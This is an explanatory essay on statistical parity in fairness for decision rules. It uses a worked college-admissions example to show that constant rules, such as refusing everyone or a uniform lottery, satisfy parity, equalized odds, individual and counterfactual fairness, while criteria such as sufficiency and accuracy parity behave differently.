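# Statistical parity and constant decision rules: why equal group averages do not rule out treating everyone badly

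## What does statistical parity require?

Statistical parity is a test of fairness for rules used to make decisions about people. A rule passes if every social group receives the favourable decision at the same rate, for instance if a college admits the same share of male and female applicants. Researchers mostly apply the test to automated decisions, such as those of a program that screens job applications, but it works just as well for a person following written rules, such as an admissions officer. The test requires every group to have the same rate but doesn't specify what that rate should be, so a college passes whether it rejects every applicant or admits them all.

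### One college, two groups

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a college, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. Of these, 300 from group A and 120 from group B are qualified, meaning that they would finish the course if they got in.

A *decision function* (called a *classifier* in machine learning) is any procedure that turns what the college knows about an applicant into an answer. The answer can be a yes or no, a score, or a probability, such as a 40% chance of winning a place in a draw. The *protected attribute* is the feature that sorts people into the groups being compared, usually one named in discrimination law, such as sex, race or religion. The *true label* is the fact about a person that the decision should track, here whether the applicant is qualified.

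Each group has a *base rate*, the share of its members who are qualified, and a *selection rate*, the share who receive the favourable decision. The base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The college's decisions determine the selection rates but don't change the base rates.

*Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that agree with the true label. *Recall* is the share of qualified applicants whom the college admits. A useless rule can still have high accuracy. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of a rule that predicts that no one will have a fatal traffic accident in the coming year. The rule is nearly always right but worthless for judging risk. In a less extreme case, if the college rejects all 1,000 applicants, it is right about the 580 who are unqualified, so its accuracy is 58%, but its recall is zero.

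### The definition

Write D = 1 for a yes and D = 0 for a no, and let A stand for the protected attribute, with the value a for members of group A and b for members of group B. For yes/no decisions, statistical parity is the equation

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

or in words: the probability of a yes, given that the person belongs to the first group, equals the probability of a yes given that the person belongs to the second. With more than two groups the equation has to hold for every pair. The college satisfies it by admitting 240 people from group A and 160 from group B, since 240/600 and 160/400 both come to 40%. It satisfies it equally at 0% and at 100%.

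| Rule | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Difference in selection rates | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit exactly the qualified | 300 (50%) | 120 (30%) | 20 points | 100% | 100% |
| Admit 40% of each group, qualified first | 240 (40%) | 160 (40%) | 0 | 90% | 86% |
| Admit nobody | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 | 58% | 0% |
| Admit everybody | 600 (100%) | 400 (100%) | 0 | 42% | 100% |

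The only rule in the table that violates parity is the one that makes no mistakes. A perfect rule violates parity whenever base rates differ, because its selection rates equal the base rates. To reach 40% in both groups, the college has to refuse at least 60 qualified people from group A and admit at least 40 unqualified people from group B. Parity does not require the college to choose well, so it would also hold if the college admitted 240 qualified applicants from group A and 160 unqualified ones from group B.

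*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness as other names for statistical parity. "Independence" is the most informative name because the general condition is that the decision is statistically independent of the protected attribute, written D ⊥ A. This means that for any set of possible decisions, the probability that a person's decision falls in the set is the same in every group (*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, 2026). For a yes/no decision, it is enough to check that admission rates are equal across groups, since the refusal rate is one minus the admission rate.

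Independence runs in both directions. If knowing someone's group is no help in guessing the decision, then knowing the decision is no help in guessing the group. With 240 and 160 admitted, group A makes up 60% of the entering class, which is also its share of the applicants. This is how Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, put the condition in words: the people who receive a given decision have the same demographics as the population as a whole. (When the college refuses everybody there is no entering class to inspect, but the people it refused are the whole pool and so match the pool exactly.)

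Real rules rarely satisfy parity exactly, so people usually measure how far off they are by the parity gap, which is the selection rate of one group minus that of the other. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, illustrate it with ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women got an offer, so the gap is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points. Ten people are too few to prove much, since an employer who made six offers at random would give four or more of them to men about a quarter of the time. Kamiran and Calders discuss significance tests for this reason, but they measure discrimination by the gap itself, because a test can show that there is a difference but not how bad it is.

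Others prefer a ratio. American employment guidelines from 1978 contain the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that an employer may face a discrimination claim if one group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of another's. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe it as parity with some leeway, and cite evidence that vendors of hiring software treat it as a hard limit. In an example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a program accepts four of seven men (57%) and two of five women (40%). The gap is 17 percentage points and the ratio is 0.7, so the program would fail the four-fifths rule. If the program accepted nobody, the gap would be zero, but the ratio would be undefined because it would be zero divided by zero.

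### Equal averages and equal distributions

If each yes is coded as 1 and each no as 0, a group's selection rate is the average of its members' numbers. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) treats many fairness criteria as requirements that some quantity have the same average in both groups. For yes/no decisions, requiring equal averages is the same as requiring equal distributions, because the share of ones determines the share of zeros.

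Two groups can have the same average wage but different distributions of wages. If an employer pays everyone in one group 10, and in the other pays half the people 20 and half nothing, both groups average 10. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity*, call equality of averages *weak* demographic parity and equality of entire distributions *strong* demographic parity. The employer's wages satisfy the weak form but violate the strong one. Strong parity always implies weak parity, because identical distributions have identical averages. Tierny and colleagues also divide a linear model's departure from strong parity into a part due to unequal means and a part due to unequal spread. In the wage example, the departure is due entirely to unequal spread.

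Recent work on numerical predictions generally means the strong form when it speaks of demographic parity. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026), for example, defines it as the prediction having the same distribution in every group. Scores give a practical reason to want this, because a score usually turns into a yes or no at some cut-off, and cut-offs move. Say that half of group A scores 30 and half 60, while half of group B scores 40 and half 90. With a pass mark of 50, each group passes at a rate of 50%. Raise the mark to 70 and the rates become 0% and 50%. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) makes the general point: parity at one threshold is no guarantee of parity at another, whereas a score that is independent of group gives parity at all of them. (The threshold has to be the same for everybody, of course.)

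Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, argue that the strong form often reduces accuracy a great deal, partly by equalising parts of the distribution that nobody was worried about. They propose equalising the groups only at a few chosen points, much as pay-reporting rules in the European Union and Britain concentrate on medians and quartiles. The choice of points determines which differences are detected. In the wage example, comparing medians would miss the difference between the groups, since both medians are 10 under the usual convention of averaging the two middle values. The difference shows up in the quartiles, which are 10 and 10 in one group and 0 and 20 in the other.

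Unlike ordinary parity, one of the constraints in that paper sets the figure that the groups must share, for instance by requiring that exactly 30% of each group earn at or below a given wage. An employer who pays everyone the same wage cannot meet this constraint, because either everyone is at or below that threshold or no one is. The same employer satisfies ordinary parity, weak or strong, whatever the wage is.

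### Where the criterion came from, and why people want it

Comparing selection rates is older than machine learning, as the four-fifths rule shows. The computer-science version dates from about the time of *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), which posed the problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given yes/no attribute. Kamiran and Calders took this further two years later. One of their motivating cases is an employment bureau that wants to automate part of how it matches candidates to jobs. Its records show that white men were systematically favoured for senior posts, and a model trained on those records will learn the same favouritism.

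Kamiran and Calders wanted the most accurate classifier with a gap of zero, and they separately assumed that the overall share of positive decisions should stay close to the share in the data, as it would for a bank with a fixed number of loans. A college that refused everybody would satisfy parity but break this assumption. One of their methods keeps the share fixed by swapping labels in pairs. Among the ten job applicants, it changes the label of the refused woman whom a ranking model scores highest to an acceptance, and that of the accepted man whom it scores lowest to a refusal. Each sex then has three offers out of five, and the total is still six. At the college where 42% of all applicants are qualified, parity and this assumption together would mean admitting 42% of each group, or 252 people from group A and 168 from group B. The college would make at least 96 mistakes, 48 in each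 group, which agrees with their formula for the accuracy a perfect classifier must give up.

Parity is appealing largely because one can compute selection rates without knowing the true labels. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. In the paper's invented example, a bank shortlists 1,800 of 6,000 mortgage applicants who have been in the housing market for a long time, and 600 of 2,000 who are new to it. Both rates are 30%, so parity holds. To compute recall, the bank would also have to know who was going to repay, which could take ten years to discover, and a real bank would never find out about the people it turned down.

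Even where labels exist, there may be good reason not to trust them. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that a college's past admissions reflect somebody's judgement, whereas graduating with high marks is a fact about the student. Often only the admissions record is available. Measuring a rule against that record treats the old prejudices as correct and penalizes any rule that departs from them. The selection rate avoids this problem, but it leaves out qualification altogether.

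Parity's other attraction is that it applies even when decisions depend on group membership through proxies. Deleting the protected attribute from the data is often not enough to prevent this, because other features can carry the same information. According to *Classification*, visiting a particular website may be only slightly more common among women than among men, but a browsing history contains many such differences, and together they can identify a person's sex fairly reliably. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an automated screening system at St George's Hospital Medical School. It was built on the decisions of earlier human screeners, who had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, and it ended up linking applicants' race and birthplace to a lower chance of acceptance. Parity is a condition on the decisions themselves, so a difference in selection rates violates it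 even if proxies produced the difference.

Dwork and colleagues credited the criterion with this but thought it inadequate by itself. They worried, among other things, that a decision maker could deliberately pick unqualified members of a group, at the required rate, to build a case against the group later. Whether groups are morally owed equal rates is a separate question, and Hertweck and colleagues found that the literature seldom addresses it with arguments from moral philosophy.

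Dwork and colleagues also considered a lender that wants both parity and similar treatment for people with similar credit. In their example, the lender shows people one of two loan advertisements, one with better terms than the other. Suppose that everyone in a minority has low credit, while the majority includes people with low credit and people with high credit. Let p be the chance that a low-credit person sees the better advertisement and q the chance for a high-credit person. The minority's rate is p. The majority's rate is a weighted average of p and q, so it equals p only if q equals p. Everyone then has the same chance of seeing the better offer, and parity holds whether that chance is high, low or zero. Dwork and colleagues described such solutions as trivial but fair, because everyone is treated identically. Their objection was that these solutions ignore the lender's own interests.

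## Why does a constant rule pass, and which other criteria does it pass?

The lender's only solution was to give everyone the same chance of seeing the better advertisement, and parity held whatever that chance was. Parity also holds for any *constant decision function*, a rule that gives every person the same decision or the same lottery over decisions. Refusing everyone is a constant rule, and so is giving every applicant a 40% chance of a place.

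### The proof

Suppose a rule gives every person the same probability c of a yes. A group's selection rate is the average of its members' probabilities, and the average of a number that never varies is the number itself. So for every group a,

P(D = 1 | A = a) = c

Every group has the same selection rate, which is what parity requires. The rule is deterministic if c is 0 or 1, and a lottery if c is in between. The argument also works when there are more than two possible decisions. If a college gives every student a 10% chance of a full scholarship, a 20% chance of a half scholarship and a 70% chance of nothing, the chance of getting at least a half scholarship is 30% in every group. The whole distribution of decisions is also the same in every group, so a constant rule satisfies strong parity as well as weak parity.

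Parity is about probabilities, so a lottery can satisfy it and still admit the two groups at different rates. If the college tosses a fair coin for each of its 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, the two admission rates will usually differ by a few percentage points by chance.

The proof doesn't rely on any fact about the applicants, including how many groups there are, whether their base rates differ, or whether anybody has recorded the protected attribute. A constant rule therefore satisfies parity for sex, race, handedness and every combination of them, and it will still do so if next year's applicants are completely different. Most other rules that satisfy parity do so only for particular groups in a particular pool. A college that admits 240 people from group A and 160 from group B has equal rates for those two groups in that year's pool, but it may favour men over women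 within both.

Constant rules are the only ones that satisfy parity for every possible way of dividing people into groups. If a rule gives some people a better chance than others, then the people with an above-average chance and everyone else form two groups with different selection rates. Adding more protected attributes to the test can therefore exclude other rules, but never a constant one.

### The diagonal

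Every decision rule can be plotted as a point in a square, with group A's selection rate along the bottom and group B's up the side, both running from 0% to 100%. The rule that admits exactly the qualified is at 50% for A and 30% for B. Parity requires the two rates to be equal, so the rules that satisfy it lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner, where the college refuses everyone, to the top right, where it admits everyone. The college can choose any rate for one group, as long as it uses the same rate for the other.

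A constant rule that selects everyone with probability c has a selection rate of c in both groups. This puts it at the point (c, c), so constant rules fill the whole diagonal. Every rule that satisfies parity therefore has the same selection rates as some constant rule. Someone who looks only at selection rates can't tell a college that admits the best 40% of each group from one that gives every applicant a 40% chance in a lottery.

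Constant rules still pass if an auditor allows some leeway. If the auditor tolerates a gap of up to five percentage points, the passing region widens from the diagonal to a band, with the constant rules along its middle. Under the four-fifths rule, the region is a wedge that narrows to a point at the corner where the college refuses everyone.

Picking out a single point on the diagonal requires a further condition. A fixed number of places to fill would be enough, but a limit of *at most* 420 places would still allow any admission rate from 0% to 42%. Maximizing accuracy also picks out a point, though not always an attractive one. At this college, refusing everyone is more accurate than admitting everyone, and the lotteries fall in between, so the most accurate constant rule is to refuse everyone.

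### Equalized odds and accuracy

The table shows the quantities that other common criteria compare, for four constant rules. Each cell gives the value for group A, then group B. For the lotteries, these are expected values.

| | Refuse everyone | Admit everyone | 40% lottery | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 40%, 40% | 50%, 50% |
| Share of qualified people admitted (recall) | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 40%, 40% | 50%, 50% |
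| Share of unqualified people admitted | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 40%, 40% | 50%, 50% |
| Accuracy | 50%, 70% | 50%, 30% | 50%, 54% | 50%, 50% |
| Qualified share of those admitted | nobody admitted | 50%, 30% | 50%, 30% | 50%, 30% |
| Qualified share of those refused | 50%, 30% | nobody refused | 50%, 30% | 50%, 30% |

*Equalized odds* is parity applied separately to the qualified and the unqualified. Write Y = 1 for a qualified applicant and Y = 0 for an unqualified one. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) defines the criterion as independence of decision and group given the true label:

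P(D = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | Y = y), for every group a and both values of y

Equalized odds was designed to remedy known flaws in parity, and in some ways it does. The perfect rule satisfies it, because that rule admits all the qualified people and none of the unqualified ones in both groups. A college that admits 240 qualified people from group A and 160 unqualified people from group B fails it, because recall is 80% in group A and zero in group B. But a constant rule still passes. If everyone has a 40% chance of admission, the college will on average admit 120 of the 300 qualified people and 120 of the 300 unqualified people in group A, and 48 of the 120 qualified people and 112 of the 280 unqualified people in group B. All four shares are 40%. If the college refuses everyone, all four are zero.

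Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, plot rules on a graph with the share of unqualified people accepted on one axis and the share of qualified people rejected on the other. A constant rule that accepts each person with probability c accepts a share c of the unqualified and rejects 1 − c of the qualified. The two shares add up to 1, so all the constant rules lie on a straight line, and every rule that does better than chance lies below it. Equalized odds requires the two groups to be at the same point on the graph. That point can be anywhere, including on the line, so constant rules satisfy equalized odds.

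A constant rule also satisfies any criterion that requires decisions to be independent of group among people who share some further characteristic, such as the same exam grade or the same job. This is because its decisions don't depend on anything about a person.

*Accuracy parity* behaves differently. It requires the share of correct decisions to be the same in each group, and whether a decision is correct depends on the person as well as the rule. Refusing everyone is right about 300 of the 600 people in group A and 280 of the 400 in group B, or 50% and 70%, so it fails. Admitting everyone fails too, with 50% and 30%. Tossing a fair coin passes, since a coin is right half the time about anybody. In general, if the base rates are π_a and π_b, the accuracy of a constant rule differs between the groups by

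(2c − 1)(π_a − π_b)

which is zero only if c is one half or the base rates are equal. So accuracy parity does exclude the refusal of everyone at this college, but only because the two groups have different shares of qualified people. It doesn't exclude bad rules in general. A college that admitted exactly the unqualified would be wrong about everyone and would score 0% in both groups.

### Sufficiency

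Equalized odds starts from the true label and compares decisions. *Sufficiency* starts from the decision and compares true labels:

P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = d), for every decision d and group a

At the college, sufficiency requires that the people admitted be equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from, and likewise for the people refused. A constant rule usually fails this test. Its decisions carry no information about anyone, so a person's chance of being qualified given the decision is still their group's base rate. If the college refuses everyone, 50% of the people it refuses from group A are qualified, compared with 30% from group B. A constant rule satisfies sufficiency if and only if the base rates are equal.

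The same thing happens with scores. A score is *calibrated* for a group if, for example, 60% of the members who score 0.6 turn out to be qualified. Pleiss and colleagues point out that the only constant score calibrated for a group is the group's base rate, which is 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B. No constant score is therefore calibrated for both groups. A score of 0.42 for everyone is calibrated for the applicants as a whole, but it is too low for group A and too high for group B.

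When base rates differ, requiring calibration and equalized odds together rules out constant rules, but it also rules out every other imperfect score. On a graph of error rates, each group's calibrated scores form a line that starts at zero error and has a slope that depends on the group's base rate. Equalized odds requires the two groups to have the same error rates, and their lines meet only at zero error.

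Predictive parity, a close relative of sufficiency, is undefined for constant rules. It requires each of two ratios to be equal across groups: the qualified share of those admitted and the qualified share of those refused. When the college admits nobody, the first ratio is zero divided by zero. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, give a method for turning calibrated scores into the best yes/no decisions that satisfy sufficiency. They restrict their main analysis to rules that are not constant. In an appendix, they handle constant rules by applying sufficiency only to combinations of decision and group that actually occur, so it still gives a definite answer. The college that refuses everyone fails sufficiency because the qualified share of those refused is 50% in one group and 30% in the other.

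This convention has an odd consequence, which Benger and Ligett spell out. Suppose the college admits all of group A and refuses all of group B. Everyone it admits comes from one group and everyone it refuses from the other, so there is no pair of shares to compare and sufficiency holds. On the square of selection rates this rule is at the bottom right corner, as far from parity as a rule can be. (They note that one can read it as predicting each person's group base rate, which makes the result less surprising.)

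Even when sufficiency rules out refusing everyone, it can still allow the college to refuse everyone in one group. The college could refuse all 400 people from group B, of whom 30% are qualified. From group A, it could admit 210 qualified and 90 unqualified people and refuse the other 300, of whom 90 are qualified. The qualified share of those refused is 30% in both groups, so sufficiency holds, although none of the 120 qualified people in group B gets in.

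### Individual and counterfactual fairness

The criteria so far compare groups. Dwork and colleagues proposed *individual fairness*, the requirement that people who are similar for the task receive similar decisions. Somebody, perhaps a regulator, has to supply a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, running from 0 for people who are alike in all relevant ways to 1 for people who are completely different. If M(x) is the lottery that person x faces, the rule has to satisfy

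distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For yes/no decisions, the simplest distance between two lotteries is the difference between their chances of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of admission may differ by at most ten percentage points.

Under a constant rule, the difference in treatment is zero for every pair. A distance is never negative, so a constant rule passes however the regulator measures similarity. Dwork and colleagues pointed out that some rule always satisfies the condition, because one can give everybody the same lottery. They used a loss function, which measures how bad each decision is, to choose among the rules that satisfy it. The condition limits how differently a college can treat similar people but doesn't require it to treat different people differently, so the strongest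 applicant and the weakest can get the same refusal.

Requiring both individual fairness and parity can leave only constant rules. Suppose two applicants are at distance 0 if both are qualified or both unqualified, and at distance 1 otherwise. Individual fairness then gives all qualified people the same chance p and all unqualified people the same chance r. The selection rates are 0.5p + 0.5r in group A and 0.3p + 0.7r in group B, so the gap is 0.2(p − r). Parity requires this gap to be zero, so p must equal r. Without parity, the gap can reach 20 percentage points, as it does under the perfect rule. Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this. The largest gap that individual fairness allows is the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group must move for it to match the other. Here that distance is 0.2, because 20% of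 group B would have to change from unqualified to qualified, at a distance of 1 each.

Parity requires the gap to be zero, so p must equal r. Like the lender, a college that wants to satisfy both criteria can therefore use only constant rules.

*Counterfactual fairness* compares each person with the same person in a hypothetical world where they belong to another group. Write D(a′) for the decision the person would have received as a member of group a′. The criterion is

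P(D(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D = 1 | X = x, A = a)

for every set of features x and all groups a and a′. This is stricter than leaving the protected attribute out of the data. If a person had been of another race, their schooling might have been different, and therefore their test scores too, and the hypothetical decision has to take that into account. To work out what would have changed, one needs a causal graph, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Under a constant rule no arrow leads from anything about the person to the decision, so the decision stays the same in the hypothetical world and the rule passes. Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, use such cases in a general proposition about rules that treat people badly while meeting standard criteria.

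*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) surveys several criteria of this causal kind. Giving every applicant the same chance satisfies nearly all of them, but it can fail counterfactual predictive parity, which requires that the same share of refused applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. This is the half of sufficiency that concerns refusals, and refusing everyone fails it for the same reason, since 50% of group A and 30% of group B would have graduated if admitted.

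### When only constant rules are left

Nilforoshan and colleagues also proved that, in some common settings, constant rules are the only ones that pass one prominent causal criterion.

The criterion is *path-specific fairness*. In the paper's example, a college knows each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both how well prepared an applicant is and their test score. Preparation also affects the test score. The college may accept race influencing admission through preparation but not through, say, access to test coaching. So it imagines changing an applicant's race only along the path it objects to, from race to opportunities to test score, while leaving their preparation unchanged. Path-specific fairness requires that applicants with a given race and score have the same average chance of admission before and after this imagined change.

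It sounds like a moderate requirement, but the following argument shows how much it rules out. Suppose there are only two possible scores, high and low, and that the applicants with the best chance of admission are the high scorers in group A, at 80%. Imagine them in group B. Some would still have had high scores and others low ones; say the split is 70 to 30. The criterion then requires

80% = 0.7 × (chance for high scorers in B) + 0.3 × (chance for low scorers in B)

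Neither of the chances on the right can be above 80%, because that is the highest chance anybody has. Their average can therefore be 80% only if both are 80%, so everyone in group B has an 80% chance. If the low scorers in group A were in group B, they would be some mixture of high and low scorers, all with an 80% chance, so their own chance must also be 80%. Everybody therefore has the same chance, whatever their score.

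The argument works for any finite number of scores. Its main condition is that, among applicants with any given race and score, at least a few would have had each of the other possible scores after the imagined change. If the change moved everybody's score by exactly ten points, the argument would fail, and the college could satisfy the criterion with two cut-offs ten points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such exact shifts are rare in practice, which seems right for an effect as variable as that of schooling on test scores.

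The theorem also requires that race affect everything else the college knows about an applicant. If the college also knows applicants' ages, and race has no effect on age, then admission may depend on age but still not on the test score. Finally, the criterion has to hold separately for every combination of features the college observes. Some versions require it only on average over broader classes of people, and the theorem doesn't apply to those. A defender of path-specific fairness could reasonably adopt one of them. Counterfactual fairness can't be weakened this way, because by definition it covers every path and every combination of features. In the admissions example, it too allows only constant rules.

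The theorem puts the college back on the diagonal but does not determine which point on it is best. Nilforoshan and colleagues add a limit on places and assume that every admission has some value to the college, so the best remaining rule is a lottery that fills all the places. If admissions had no value, a lottery that admitted no one would do just as well. In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, another rule with the same number of places admitted more people from the disadvantaged group and produced more graduates than the lottery that fills every place.

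*Equal opportunity* is the half of equalized odds that concerns qualified people, so it requires only equal recall. Many non-constant rules satisfy it, but Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that for some populations none of those rules is more accurate than the best constant one. Earlier work had shown this for algorithms that also had to protect the privacy of the people in their data, and Pinzón and colleagues showed that the privacy condition isn't needed.

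One of their examples, in whole numbers, has 400 applicants from the north and 400 from the south. The college can judge each applicant only by whether their file is weak or strong.

| | Applicants | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| North, weak file | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| North, strong file | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| South, weak file | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| South, strong file | 200 | 160 (80%) |

Admitting everyone is the correct decision for 520 of the 800 applicants, or 65%. Without a fairness requirement, the college could raise accuracy to about 69% by refusing the northerners with weak files, most of whom are unqualified. But recall would be 36% in the north and 100% in the south.

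Suppose the college refuses only 100 of the northerners with weak files. It gains ten correct decisions, because 55 of them are unqualified and 45 are qualified, but northern recall falls by 21 percentage points. To lower southern recall by as much, the college has to refuse about 89 southerners, even if all of them have weak files. About 66 of these are qualified, so it loses 44 correct decisions in the south. Any other departure from admitting everyone also loses more than it gains, so admitting everyone is the most accurate rule with equal recall.

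With different numbers, a college that cared only about accuracy and equal opportunity would do best to refuse everyone. Suppose 100 of the northerners each have an 80% chance of being qualified and all the other applicants have a 10% chance. Admitting those 100 would mean 60 more correct decisions than refusing them. But northern recall would then be 73%, and to match it the college would have to admit 73% of the southerners more or less at random. About 29 of them would be qualified and 262 would not, so the added errors would outweigh the 60 correct decisions gained.

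This can happen only when the files leave doubt about who is qualified. If the files showed exactly who was qualified, the college could admit those people and no one else, which would give it perfect accuracy and equal recall. Real files almost always leave some doubt, but that doesn't make such populations common. Pinzón and colleagues prove that they exist and give a condition under which a rule can satisfy equal opportunity and still do better than a constant rule.

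### A rule that varies and still satisfies parity

If the college can use group membership, it can satisfy parity without a constant rule by ranking each group separately and admitting the top 40% of each. Often the law or the college's own policy forbids using race or sex as an input. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, ask whether any worthwhile rule is left in that case. They consider numerical predictions, such as a predicted salary, and strong parity, meaning that the whole distribution of predictions has to be the same in both groups.

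Suppose people's features follow bell curves that are wider in group 2 than in group 1. Any prediction that is a weighted sum of the features will also be more spread out in group 2, unless all the weights are zero, which makes the prediction constant. So an analyst who considers only linear formulas and requires exact parity without using group membership will end up with a constant prediction, however much data there is.

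Nonlinear formulas can do better. The construction in Chzhen and Schreuder first finds the group in which each profile of features is more common. Suppose a profile describes 30 of every 100 people in group 1 and 10 of every 100 in group 2. Ten from each cancel out, leaving group 1 with a surplus of 20. Parity depends only on these surpluses, because the parts that cancel contribute equally to both groups.

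The profiles in each surplus are then ranked by their most accurate predictions. A profile at the 75th percentile of group 1's surplus gets the same final prediction as one at the 75th percentile of group 2's surplus. The two surpluses then have the same distribution of predictions, so the groups do as well. Profiles that are equally common in both groups keep their original prediction. The proof assumes that no sizeable part of either surplus shares a single predicted value, since ties would make the ranking ambiguous.

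The designer can choose the prediction for each percentile. If each prediction is halfway between the two surpluses' original predictions at that percentile, the rule also satisfies another criterion, that the average squared distance from the most accurate predictions is the same in both groups. Chzhen and Schreuder believed this was the first explicit example of a non-constant prediction that meets both criteria without using group membership. (A constant prediction can also meet both. If the groups' average predictions differ, exactly one constant does, much as the fair coin was the only constant rule to satisfy accuracy parity.) For yes/no decisions, *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) later worked out the form of the most accurate rule under the same restriction, again by comparing averages over the two surpluses.

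So a rule can satisfy parity without being constant, even when it can't use group membership. Parity also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of treatment under these varying rules, because it still holds if the designer sets the shared predictions very low.

Chzhen and Schreuder advise against using their own rule, for a different reason. Although group membership is not an input, the rule in effect infers it from the profile. Everyone with the profile in the example gets the treatment meant for group 1, including people from group 2. If group 2 is the disadvantaged group, the rule may lower the predictions for its members who most resemble group 1. Chzhen and Schreuder suggest allowing group membership as an input and making a separate rule for each group.

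## Does the objection matter if nobody would choose such a rule?

A defender of parity may ask why anyone should worry about a rule that no college would adopt, since a college that rejected every applicant would soon have no students. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes such a rule, a system called Universal Rejection that advises a college to deny every application. Similar applicants get similar decisions, but those who would have done well at college can still complain of unfair treatment. Fleisher uses the example against individual fairness, but it is an equally good objection to parity.

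Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, replies that refusing everyone need not be discrimination, since it need not put people at a disadvantage because of their group. He adds that it serves a decision maker very poorly if they want reasonable accuracy and a certain share of acceptances. This second point depends on the decision maker's goals and the number of places to fill, neither of which is part of statistical parity.

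### What the college wants

People rarely choose a rule by parity alone. They usually look for the most accurate or most profitable rule that satisfies it. Defenders of parity can therefore reply that a college that wants good students will never settle on a useless constant rule.

Whether that is true depends on what the college knows and what its mistakes cost. Say that admitting a qualified applicant is worth 1 to the college, admitting an unqualified one costs it c, and refusing anybody is worth 0. Suppose the files carry no information, so the college knows each group's base rate but can't tell who is qualified. If it admits all 1,000 applicants, it gets 420 qualified students and 580 unqualified ones, and the total value is

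420 − 580c

Refusing everyone is worth 0, and admitting everyone is worth 420 − 580c. Any other rule that satisfies parity admits some share p of each group and is worth p × (420 − 580c) on average, which lies between those two values. So the best rule is to admit everyone if c is below 420/580, or about 0.72, and to refuse everyone if c is above it.

| Cost of an unqualified admission (c) | Admit everyone | 40% lottery | Refuse everyone | Admit all of group A and none of group B (violates parity) |
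|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 188 | 75 | 0 | 180 |
| 0.6 | 72 | 29 | 0 | 120 |
| 0.8 | −44 | −18 | 0 | 60 |
| 1.0 | −160 | −64 | 0 | 0 |

A value of 0.72 for c is not extreme. Maximizing accuracy means setting c to 1, so that a wrong admission counts as much as a right one. A lender that earns 500 if a borrower repays and loses 5,000 if the borrower defaults has a c of 10. Lenders can still do business because most borrowers repay, whereas only 42% of these applicants are qualified. When c is 0.8, the college would prefer to admit group A and refuse group B. That would violate parity, so the best remaining rule is to refuse everyone, which is worse for group A and no better for group B.

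Better information makes refusing everyone less attractive. Suppose that 60% of qualified applicants and 30% of unqualified ones have strong files. If the college admits 1% of each group, all with strong files, then on average 5.85 of the ten people it admits are qualified and 4.15 are not. Admitting them is worthwhile as long as c is below about 1.41. With perfect information, the college would always do better to admit somebody, since it could pick a few qualified people from each group. So the reply is right about decision makers who have good information and can tolerate some mistakes. But a college with these files and a c of 2 would still do best to refuse everyone.

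Sometimes the decision maker's goal also does protect people. Dwork and colleagues imagine a lender that is hostile to a minority and replaces the advertisement its members mostly see with a message meant to drive customers away. Parity would require the lender to drive away majority customers at the same rate, and it presumably wants their business. But this protects people only because the lender needs some of them as customers. A monopoly employer may have much less need to treat applicants well, and a benefits office with orders to cut spending may best meet its goal by turning everyone down.

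In all these cases the goal is the decision maker's, not the applicants'. If c rises from 0.6 to 0.8 because dropouts have become more expensive for the college, its best rule under parity changes from admitting everyone to refusing everyone, even though a place is worth as much to the applicants as before.

Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, measure fairness by what decisions are worth to the people who receive them. In their simplest example, admission followed by graduation is worth 170,000 to a student, and dropping out or not getting in is worth nothing. Suppose the college admits 80% of each group, so parity holds, but the graduation rate among those it admits is 20 percentage points lower in the protected group. The average applicant from that group gets 0.8 × 0.2 × 170,000 = 27,200 less. This measure is a better guide to the applicants' interests than the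 selection rate, but it still only compares groups. If the college refuses everyone, the average benefit is zero in both groups and the difference disappears.

### A fixed number of places

Many decision makers have a set number of places to fill. A college that must admit exactly 420 of its 1,000 applicants can't refuse everyone or admit everyone.

The college can still draw 420 names at random. Every applicant then has a 42% chance of admission, so the rule is constant, and on average it admits 176 qualified people. If the college could tell who was qualified, it could admit 372 of them and still satisfy parity by taking the best 42% of each group. So a college that wants good students and has useful files wouldn't hold the lottery. But if the files don't help identify who is qualified, every rule that fills the places and satisfies parity, including the lottery, does equally well on average.

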